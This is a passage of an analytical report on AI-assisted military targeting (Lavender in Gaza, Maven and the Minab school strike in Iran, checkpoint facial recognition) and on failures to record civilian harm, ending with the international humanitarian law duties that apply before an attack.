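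Policy and software also multiply each other's effects. A list of 37,000 people would lead to few strikes on homes if officers were not allowed to endanger any civilians, and a limit of 20 civilians would lead to comparatively few deaths if officers had only a few dozen senior commanders to attack. It may therefore be impossible to attribute one share of the deaths to software and the rest to policy.

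Software may have affected the policy itself. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. B. said that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. If leaders would have set stricter limits without software that supplied a reason for each strike, the software contributed more to the bombing than the target counts suggest.

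The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. Neustein's opinion article *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026) presents Lavender as unavoidable in this war. According to a summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she cites the hostages, the threat on several fronts and foreign pressure to finish quickly, and argues that attacks might have been less precise without it. This argument is plausible if the army would have bombed as heavily without the software, but it fails if analysts working by hand would have found fewer junior militants to attack.

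Records of where each target came from would best settle the matter. Investigators could use them to count the strikes that began with Lavender or the Gospel and compare their results with those of strikes that began with human sources. Such records may be incomplete, because the Post found that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between the two kinds of source. Investigators would also need each day's threshold, quota and casualty limit to see which of these changed before strikes increased.

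Differences between units could serve as a natural experiment. Some units accepted a listing in Lavender as proof, while others required an overheard admission. If the first group attacked far more people under the same casualty limits and with similar areas to cover, the way officers used the software made a large difference. If both groups attacked at similar rates, their shared policy would be the better explanation.

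From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat, and the rules tightened again in January. The military's use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 between February and May. This drop is consistent with policy controlling the scale of the bombing, but the army was also saving bombs by then, and much of Gaza's housing was already in ruins. The officers disagree about when the mass bombing of junior militants ended. One said it lasted only a week or two, in which case it was nearly over when the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another said that tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems some weeks later. Dated strike records would show who is right, and therefore how many people died after a review that checked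 only their sex.

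## Minab: an outdated record and a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US military database had for years classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Finding it therefore did not require a program like Lavender, which reportedly searched Gaza's population for suspects.

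The fullest account of how the site became a target is Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from small decisions that added up, and that people had missed several chances to prevent it.

Some of the evidence doesn't come from these officials. Commercial satellite images show the school walled off from the base. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images, social media posts and verified videos to show that a precision strike severely damaged the school around the time of the attacks on the naval base next to it. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, an independent weapons inspector concluded that fragments photographed at the site appeared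 to come from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to possess.

Almost everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from anonymous sources, including the accounts of the analyst's 2019 note, what staff expected of Maven, and how confident the reviewers were. Several news organisations report the note, but they may have spoken to the same people.

### Ten years in which someone could have corrected the record

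In 2013 the school's site and the base were one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays a CNN report. Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Any analyst who compared a current image with the old classification could have seen that the site had changed.

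At least one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged remarks about them, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Bloomberg describes the remarks as about modifications to the site, so it is unclear whether the analyst called the building a school. A note that mentioned only new construction would have been a reason to check the site again, while one that mentioned a school would have been a reason to remove the building from every target list.

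The analyst could have alerted the people who maintained the main database, or they could have collected notes from other systems. Either step might have caught the error. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry was examining why nobody updated the classification. The intelligence came from the Modernized Integrated Database, an older Pentagon system, and from MARS, the AI-supported platform that is due to replace it. Moving to MARS would not correct the error if MARS contains the old classification and lacks the analyst's note.

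Even without the note, commanders may have had a warning. CNN's sources said that the targeting systems flagged some records on Iran as outdated and needing review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If they are right, this was probably the easiest point at which to stop the attack, because nobody had to find the analyst's note or know anything about Minab. If, for example, 300 of 1,000 records had carried a warning and each took an hour to compare with a current image, 30 analysts could have checked the flagged records in ten hours. The real number of warnings is unknown, but commanders who lacked the staff to review the flagged targets could have postponed them.

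### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Staff had only days for work that would previously have taken weeks or months, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German summary of Bloomberg's findings. The New Indian Express attributes the rush to the collapse of diplomatic negotiations shortly before the attack.

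Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which was a reason to attack many sites at once but did not require them to include a site whose record was out of date. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Bloomberg that when a country starts an operation by choice, haste is harder to justify for targets planned in advance than for those that forces find during combat (quoted in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*). The people who set the timetable could therefore have reduced the risk without knowing that the school existed.

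Staff at Central Command entered the site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven along with other possible targets. Maven's output included it as one of the targets recommended for the first day. The software shortened much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. None of the reports claims that its image recognition mistook the school for a military building. Maven apparently ranked a site that people had already misclassified.

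### Three dozen people and one assumption

About three dozen people took part in the process before the first missile launch, according to Berliner Zeitung. They included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Lawyers checked that the target was lawful and specialists estimated the harm to civilians. The commander had to decide whether there was enough intelligence and whether the precautions for civilians were adequate. The inquiry reportedly found that both questions were answered yes for Minab, and that people throughout the process were highly confident that the site belonged to the IRGC.

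If 36 people had each had an independent 5% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one of them would notice is:

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

Most of the people who reviewed the target probably had no independent chance to catch the error. A lawyer will conclude that an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target, which is correct for the facility described in the file. A specialist who estimates harm to civilians near a military building may never check whether there are children inside it.

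The imagery specialists were better placed to catch the mistake. NDTV cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because the football pitch and painted walls were already visible in 2018. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school. A new image would have been enough if the imagery was too old, but if nobody recognised the school, someone needed to ask what the building was for. People in Minab could have answered easily, since the school operated openly.

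Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, did not review the site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were not mandatory. Because a review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, it was one of the few steps that did not have to start from the site's existing classification. Bloomberg leaves open whether a review would have been enough.

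CNN's sources describe commanders who disregarded warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the description by Bloomberg's sources of people who were confident in a false classification. Both accounts could be true if so many records carried the warning that staff stopped taking it seriously, or if the summaries they read left it out, much as the invented analyst's score of 91 became "high confidence". The inquiry could settle this by reporting whether the record for Minab carried a warning and who saw it.

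### The attack and the number of dead

US officials said that strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. A resident of Minab told Amnesty International that school staff began calling parents at around 10 a.m. to collect their children. The provincial governor put the attack on the school at 10.45. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives all three times. If they are correct, the staff recognised the danger about 45 minutes before the missiles hit, but had no way to reach anyone who could cancel the attack. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school.

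In *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks investigators to consider whether those responsible should have known that the building would be full of children and teachers before midday. An attack at night might have killed far fewer people even with the building wrongly classified as military, but those who believed that classification had no reason to consider school hours.

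The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* and Straight Arrow News all cite Iranian state media but give different death tolls. The most precise figures from the count by the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran are in *UN Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ for US War Crimes in Iran*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah.

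| Origin of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | at least 175 | "many" |
| Iranian state media, in Gulf News | 168 | most |
| Iranian state media, in Straight Arrow News | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| UN mission, in Al-Ahed News | 157 | 123 |

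The highest total adds 14 teachers to 168 children. It may rest on a misunderstanding, because Gulf News gives 168 as the number of all the dead. The figure Al-Ahed attributes to the UN mission is consistent with less partisan reporting. Gulf News writes that the mission counted at least 178 deaths in two American attacks, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

The best-supported estimate is 156 or 157 dead, including 120 to 123 children, but it is not final. In March the journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any number. Amnesty and the UN mission have since reached lower totals than state media did, although outside investigators still lacked free access to Iran.

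### What staff expected of Maven

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on possible targets. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

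Palantir's statement may accurately describe its contract, but it doesn't show that the software played no part in the error. A tool can work as specified and still lead people to stop checking something. If staff believed that Maven would flag an old record, they would have taken the absence of a flag as evidence that the record was current. This would be the error of omission described earlier, although Maven may never have been designed to flag old records. Palantir could have stated this limit on the screen, and Central Command could have tested its staff's belief by giving Maven a record it knew was out of date.

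In March, other officials told The New York Times that the error was probably a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Reports also differ on Claude's role. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role and points to old data and the targeting process.

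More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 March what part AI had played in choosing the site. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while its inquiry continued.

The wrong classification predates Maven's use in this war, so people without Maven could have made the same mistake, but it is harder to say whether they would have attacked the school on 28 February. If CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, planners without Maven could have attacked only about 100 targets that day, and the school might have been left off the list or reviewed for longer. But the IRGC's navy was high among Central Command's priorities, so a site listed under its name might have made even a short list. Maven affected this strike mostly through the speed it allowed and the checking that staff thought it did.

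Unlike the people who handled the old subscriber list, the US military had information that contradicted its record in the Minab case, but each person who might have looked for it could assume that someone or something else had done so. The analyst had logged the change, the database's managers supplied an official classification, staff expected Maven to flag problems, and the commander had received answers from specialists. The officials Bloomberg cited describe such an assumption only for the staff who relied on Maven. For the others, it is an inference from their confidence in the record.

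### Why the UN mission called the attack indiscriminate

On 17 September, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council, reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The missiles were guided and hit the building they were aimed at, but under the law of armed conflict even an accurate attack can be indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective.

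According to Gulf News, the mission first ruled out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base, and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The experts found that the building was clearly identifiable as a civilian object and found no evidence of military use. The United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that it was a military target.

The mission's last step was to assess the attackers' state of mind. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the mission's finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. That finding required more than carelessness, but it did not require that anyone knew the building was a school and chose to attack it for that reason. The mission concluded that the failure to update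 and check the intelligence went beyond negligence.

This step is also the hardest to prove from outside. Al-Ahed News reports that the mission cited statements by Trump and Hegseth as evidence of the American attitude, which in its view reflected a "deprioritization of civilian harm mitigation". Such statements may show that leaders cared less about the risk to civilians in general, but they don't show what anyone knew about this building. The warnings that CNN describes would be stronger evidence if one was attached to the record for Minab and a commander saw it. Real confidence that the site was military would count against recklessness, unless the people who held it had ignored reasons for doubt. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

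The reports differ on the intelligence behind the strike. According to the mission, Reuters reports, the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it. The officials in Bloomberg's account describe an old classification and do not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, since a report that a commander was present would seem more plausible to someone who believed the building was an IRGC facility. But if such a report prompted the strike, someone had handled recent intelligence about the site and had a new opportunity to examine the site.

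The White House and the State Department rejected the findings and attacked the Human Rights Council, from which the administration had withdrawn. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) disputes this and describes the neighbouring buildings as barracks, a clinic and a gym for navy sailors. Even if Cooper was right about the base, that would not have made a separate school building a military target. Amnesty, which also called the strike unlawful, has said Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

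### The inquiry the Pentagon has not published

A preliminary military review had concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible for the strike. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

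The military also has a separate procedure for assessing the results of an attack. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of CNN's reporting, states that the first two phases were complete within a week and confirmed American responsibility. The Pentagon had reportedly not authorised the third phase, which was meant to identify the causes. In that phase, the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the available information.

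Members of Congress demanded the results of the main inquiry in July. When Bloomberg published its investigation in September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon's spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had apparently still not released it by 17 November, when Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still assessing the strike's legality from "the available evidence".

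### Checks added after the strike

Palantir has since given Maven a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. Some staff had wrongly believed that they already had a check of this kind. Adding it does not make Palantir legally responsible for the data.

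The function could help a great deal, since software can compare thousands of records with recent images faster than any team. But it can compare only the information it receives. If the analyst's 2019 note were still in a separate system, Maven could not find it, and only a new image or another source would reveal the school. Connecting the databases would make the note available, but someone would still have to decide which entry was correct.

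Staff may also rely on the new function more than they should. Suppose that ten targets out of 1,000 are wrong and that analysts working alone would find five of them. If the function finds eight and analysts stop checking unflagged targets, two errors remain instead of five. If it finds only four, six remain. Palantir and Central Command could measure how many errors the function finds by giving it test files like those for human reviewers, with outdated records of places that have become schools or clinics.

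A rule about old records would require less new technology. Before approving a planned target, a named person would have to compare its record with a current image and other recent information. A target with an overdue review would stay off the list until that person had done so. The rule would leave fewer approved targets on the first day of a war. It would have stopped the attack on the school only if the image had been recent, the person had looked at it carefully, and commanders had been unable to waive the requirement for expediency.

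## How civilians are affected, and how harm is traced back

The record for the school in Minab was wrong because nobody had updated it. Even up-to-date data about people can mislead, because it reflects how they live, and war forces them to live differently.

### How fleeing can look suspicious

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" that finds possible targets partly by analysing people's social connections. His examples of useful features, as quoted by Common Dreams, include "changing cell phone every few months, and changing addresses frequently". Human Rights Watch (2024) considers this machine very similar to Lavender, but outsiders can't establish which features Lavender uses without access to it.

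If a program does treat these habits as suspicious, fleeing can raise a civilian's score, and an attack on him can then raise other people's:

1. A strike or an evacuation order drives a family from its home.
2. The father's phone turns up in three districts within a month. When it breaks, he borrows his cousin's and later buys a used one.
3. The program learned from fighters who changed phones and addresses to avoid surveillance, so it raises his score.
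4. The score passes the threshold, and officers attack the house where he is staying.
5. The survivors and neighbours flee, and their phones start to move in the same way.
6. Nobody establishes who the man was. He stays in the data as a fighter, and everyone he used to call now has a "known militant" among their contacts.

Every phone record in this sequence could be accurate. The mistake is to interpret a displaced man's habits as a fighter's.

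A habit stops being evidence that someone is a fighter once civilians are just as likely to have it. In the earlier example of a city with 2,000 fighters and 98,000 civilians, suppose that 40% of the fighters and 4% of the civilians often change phones and addresses in peacetime. Then 800 fighters and 3,920 civilians have this habit, so about 17% of the people with it are fighters, compared with 2% of the population. Now suppose the whole city has to flee, and 90% of both groups change phones and addresses often. The habit is now shared by 1,800 fighters and 88,200 civilians, so only 2% of the people with it are fighters, the same share as in the population.

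Developers could retrain the program on wartime data or drop the feature. If they keep the peacetime weighting, the program will raise the scores of 84,280 more civilians than before. If the fighters stay in tunnels while the civilians move around, the feature will even indicate civilians rather than fighters. Gaza came close to this situation. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, virtually all residents had to leave their homes in the first ten months of the war.

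The Israeli military says it requires an independent check of the man's file, and such a check would break the loop at step 4. The loop is therefore most dangerous where review is as brief as some Israeli officers have described. The reporting on Gaza supports several of the steps but does not document all six for any one person.

Human Rights Watch based its research on public statements, press reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked more than a million phones to estimate which blocks had emptied.

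Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, so many people could not reliably charge their phones. A family could attract suspicion while its phones were moving, then be missed in the estimate of civilians present once the phones lost power.

Warnings also cause civilians to move. *Displaced Before the Strike* (Sleiman, 2026) describes people in Lebanon who left home before any attack because an evacuation message appeared on their phones. These moves are often small and repeated, and researchers find them hard to measure. A program that counted changes of address would register each one.

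### False matches at checkpoints

Facial recognition can attach suspicion to the wrong person more directly. Emelie Andersin's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, collects reports from Gaza's checkpoints. In November 2023, the UN's humanitarian office reported that displaced people had to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a facial scan. The research group Forensic Architecture identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras. The New York Times reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit ran the program and used tools such as Google Photos to pick out faces in crowds and grainy drone footage. According to whistleblowers, soldiers wrongly arrested and interrogated civilians whom the system had matched to wanted Hamas militants.

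The Times's account includes the poet Mosab Abu Toha. Soldiers called him out of a crowd at a checkpoint while he was carrying his three-year-old son, then blindfolded and interrogated him. He was free two days later. The newspaper relied on his testimony and on Israeli officers and soldiers who spoke anonymously.

Poor light, movement and awkward camera angles make false matches more likely. A longer list of wanted people does too, because the software compares each passing face with every face on the list. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match, about 0.1% of innocent passers-by will match someone on a list of 1,000 faces, rising to about 1% for a list of 10,000.

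Even a correct match only establishes who a man is. If he is on the list by mistake, better cameras will help soldiers find him more reliably. Unlike a man whom soldiers wrongly attack, one whom they wrongly arrest can at least argue with them, and his release can lead to a correction if someone records the reason for it. Andersin discusses the use of facial matches in Lavender only as a possibility, and the evidence from the checkpoints concerns arrests, not strikes.

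### Living without knowing the criteria

Some of the most detailed field research on how people live under suspicion because of their behaviour is older than current military software. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, draws on more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts about American drone strikes in north-west Pakistan. The United States attacked some people there because of how they behaved, without knowing their names. Interviewees said people avoided funerals and meetings of elders, and that some parents kept their children home from school. An organisation that represented victims helped find many of the interviewees, so the interviews are good evidence of what some people did but not of how common it was.

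A civilian who fears surveillance may leave his phone at home, replace it or stop calling certain relatives. These precautions can make him look more suspicious, because a fighter might do the same. If armed forces published the habits that raise a person's score, civilians could avoid them, but so could fighters. Armed forces therefore have a real reason to keep this information secret, which leaves civilians to guess which habits put them at risk.

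### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

After an attack, information about the harm has to reach the people who made the decisions. Someone reports the harm, and investigators establish what happened. The armed force should then correct its data, acknowledge the death and, in some cases, pay the family. In the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi construction student, this process produced little more than a letter.

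On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from al-Rawi and killed him. His brother Anmar, who had to identify the remains, described the death in an interview for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent. He said the family took two days to gather all the remains.

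Later that month, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for the 85 strikes, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). Moore told Bloomberg (2024) that Maven helped find possible targets but not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI.

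The military accepts that it killed at least one civilian that night, but its statements are hard to reconcile. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an entry in the group's archive, refers to a December 2024 report in which the military admitted two civilian deaths without making clear whether they happened in Iraq or Syria. Airwars' 2026 investigation cites a later review in which the military admitted one. In a letter dated 29 January 2025, the US Air Force's chief of staff offered the family condolences but did not explain how al-Rawi had died. Anmar says the US military paid the family nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house.

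When journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said that a comprehensive internal investigation had taken place and that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. If the military cannot know this, the lack of any sign of AI may mean only that nobody recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

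Software may still have played no part in al-Rawi's death, since Moore was talking about the strikes as a group. Even if an algorithm found the car, a person had to decide when to hit it and check who was standing nearby. To establish the software's role, an investigator would need to know what first drew attention to the car and what people checked afterwards. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image-recognition models, has since introduced a standard label for intelligence products generated by AI. If staff copied that label into the file for each strike, the military could at least identify which strikes to examine.

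### The American plan and what became of it

In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to improve how it prevents and responds to civilian harm. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the armed forces were supposed to complete by September 2025. The actions included dedicated staff in the regional commands, common procedures for assessing harm, a shared database of incidents, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and spread lessons.

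The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives. Early on, more than a dozen offices had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Even so, most of the objectives were largely complete by February 2025. That month, two senior officials proposed eliminating or shrinking much of the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but by then the Army had stopped funding the database and many of the staff had left or changed jobs. Losing the database was a setback, although testers had so far found it unusable.

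Some of the findings matter especially for targeting software. The inspector general wrote that the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, had not set a standard level of confidence for positively identifying a target, so "high confidence" on a commander's summary could mean different things in different commands. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never asked for such a standard. The Joint Staff had also not given the teams that assess civilian harm a minimum list of questions to answer, so a team could leave out whether software had proposed the target.

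The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with a civilian harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security says the report shows violations of both the policy and the law, but also mentions concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office. A former head of harm assessments at the Center told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The Pentagon insists it complies, and its under secretary for policy rejected a recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

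Some reports of harm never reach an investigator. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which had no procedure for handling it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center, whose staff had shrunk from 40 to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In May, the head of Central Command told senators that his forces had used 13,629 munitions in the war with Iran and had one active investigation into civilian casualties. He also said they had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents that harmed civilians in Iran.

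When investigations do start, they can take more than a year. Two anonymous officials described the Pentagon's unpublished casualty report for 2025 in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The report recorded 153 civilians killed by American attacks in Yemen that spring, while the Yemen Data Project counted at least 238. Another 15 attacks were still under review in August 2026, so the official number may rise. One of the officials asked how Central Command would get through hundreds of cases from Iran with only one person left on its civilian-harm team.

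British practice shows how an official count of civilian deaths can stay very low. In May 2018, the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that a drone strike in Syria had killed a civilian who rode a motorcycle into the target area at the last moment. For years this was the only civilian death it acknowledged from its air campaign against Islamic State, which it estimated had killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters. The ministry often said it had seen no evidence of others. It knew about the motorcyclist from its own drone footage, but such footage is much less likely to reveal a family inside a collapsed building.

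### When a mistake counts as a success

Unrecorded deaths also distort the figures that armed forces use to judge their software. Suppose an army kills 1,000 people whom a program had marked as fighters, and 300 of them were civilians. Families and outside organisations report 60 of the civilian deaths, and investigators confirm 15. If the army assumes that everyone else was a fighter, it will conclude that the program was right 98.5% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. If it then cuts its investigative staff and confirms only three civilian deaths, its estimate will rise to 99.7%, although the program has not improved.

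The American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific show how much depends on this assumption. According to the officials who spoke to The Intercept, the Pentagon's report counted no civilian deaths in these attacks in 2025, although they killed more than 120 people. The administration says the dead were "narcoterrorists" but has given no evidence. A senior officer had said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

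An army that doesn't know who it killed could report a range instead. Suppose investigators in the example had confirmed that 400 of the dead were fighters and 15 were civilians, and knew nothing about the other 585. The share of correct marks would be between 40% and 98.5%. To narrow the range, the army would have to investigate a random sample of the deaths, including ones that nobody had reported. Investigating only complaints would miss deaths in families where nobody survived or where the survivors didn't know where to complain.

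Counts by outside organisations help, but they also contain errors. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the Yemen campaign, 14 fewer than the Yemen Data Project counted. Organisations that rely on local reports may miss some deaths, and they may list a fighter as a civilian if his neighbours don't know about his role or don't want to mention it.

The mistakes can also get into the software. If developers retrained the program on the army's records, its examples of fighters would include 285 civilians. A test against the same records would not reveal the problem, because marking a similar civilian as a fighter would count as correct.

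### Which harms depend on AI

Many of these things happen without AI. In May 2023, an American strike in Syria meant for a senior al-Qaeda leader killed a civilian, Lotfi Misto. AI had no reported role. According to 3 News Now, members of Congress wrote that an internal investigation had found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief, and that Central Command had waited at least two weeks before opening a preliminary inquiry. CENTCOM's *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), its public statement about the case, came out a day short of a year after the strike. The people in *Living Under Drones* were avoiding funerals years before Maven existed, and officials made the cuts to the Center's staff.

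Software can increase these harms. An analyst may wrongly suspect one man because he keeps moving, but a program can apply the same reasoning to two million people at once. Faster targeting can also lead to credible reports of harm faster than investigators can close them. Ben Daniel argues that the speed of AI helped Israel to kill more Palestinians than ever before, although the target counts from Gaza don't show how much was due to that speed and how much to looser rules.

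Less of the harm is entirely new. The best candidate for a new harm is the spread of wrong labels, because a mistake about one dead man can change the scores of strangers no analyst has considered. Investigators now also have to establish whether software proposed the target. In al-Rawi's case, the military said it could not tell.

The available evidence does not establish that using AI makes an individual strike more likely to kill a civilian, that changing phones raised anyone's score in Lavender, or that a false facial match ever led to an attack. It also does not show whether people fear AI surveillance more than older forms of surveillance.

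AI might also reduce some of the harm. The Center developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are and how they live. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce such assessments by 97%. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, built with the help of Maven, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". But the 97% figure measures only speed. Someone still has to check whether the assessments are right, and in the same year the Center lost most of the people who could do that.

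## What the law requires of each person before an attack

A government's forces have the same legal duties before each attack even if it cuts the staff who study civilian harm. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully in writing. Its rules on attacks do not mention software, so a commander owes civilians the same care whether a target came from a program, an informant or an old map.

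### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48, the rule of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 50, a civilian is anyone outside the armed forces and a few similar groups, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

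Resembling a fighter, being related to one or working for a government that has an armed wing does not make someone a lawful target. When Israeli intelligence staff checked a sample of Lavender's marks, they reportedly looked for affiliation with Hamas, so their figure of 90% is not the share of marked people whom the army could lawfully attack. In wars against armed groups, lawyers disagree about members who do not fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL, holds that only members with a continuing combat role lose their protection. The United States takes a broader view of who may be attacked.

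Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target is also expected to harm civilians. Article 51 prohibits the attack if that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military gain. The rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, so a commander who expects to kill forty civilians to destroy one lorry breaks it even if the building next to the lorry turns out to be empty.

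Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and adds specific precautions:

1. Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
2. Choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it.
3. Do not launch an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm.
4. Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
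5. Warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.
6. If several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

An attack can satisfy the proportionality rule and still be unlawful. Suppose a strike on an arms depot would kill five night workers, and the depot is important enough that five deaths would not be excessive. If the commander could strike two hours later, after the shift, with the same military effect, he must wait.

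### Treaty and custom

More than 170 states have joined Protocol I, including the United Kingdom, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The treaty therefore did not bind American forces when they struck the school in Minab, and it does not bind Israel in Gaza.

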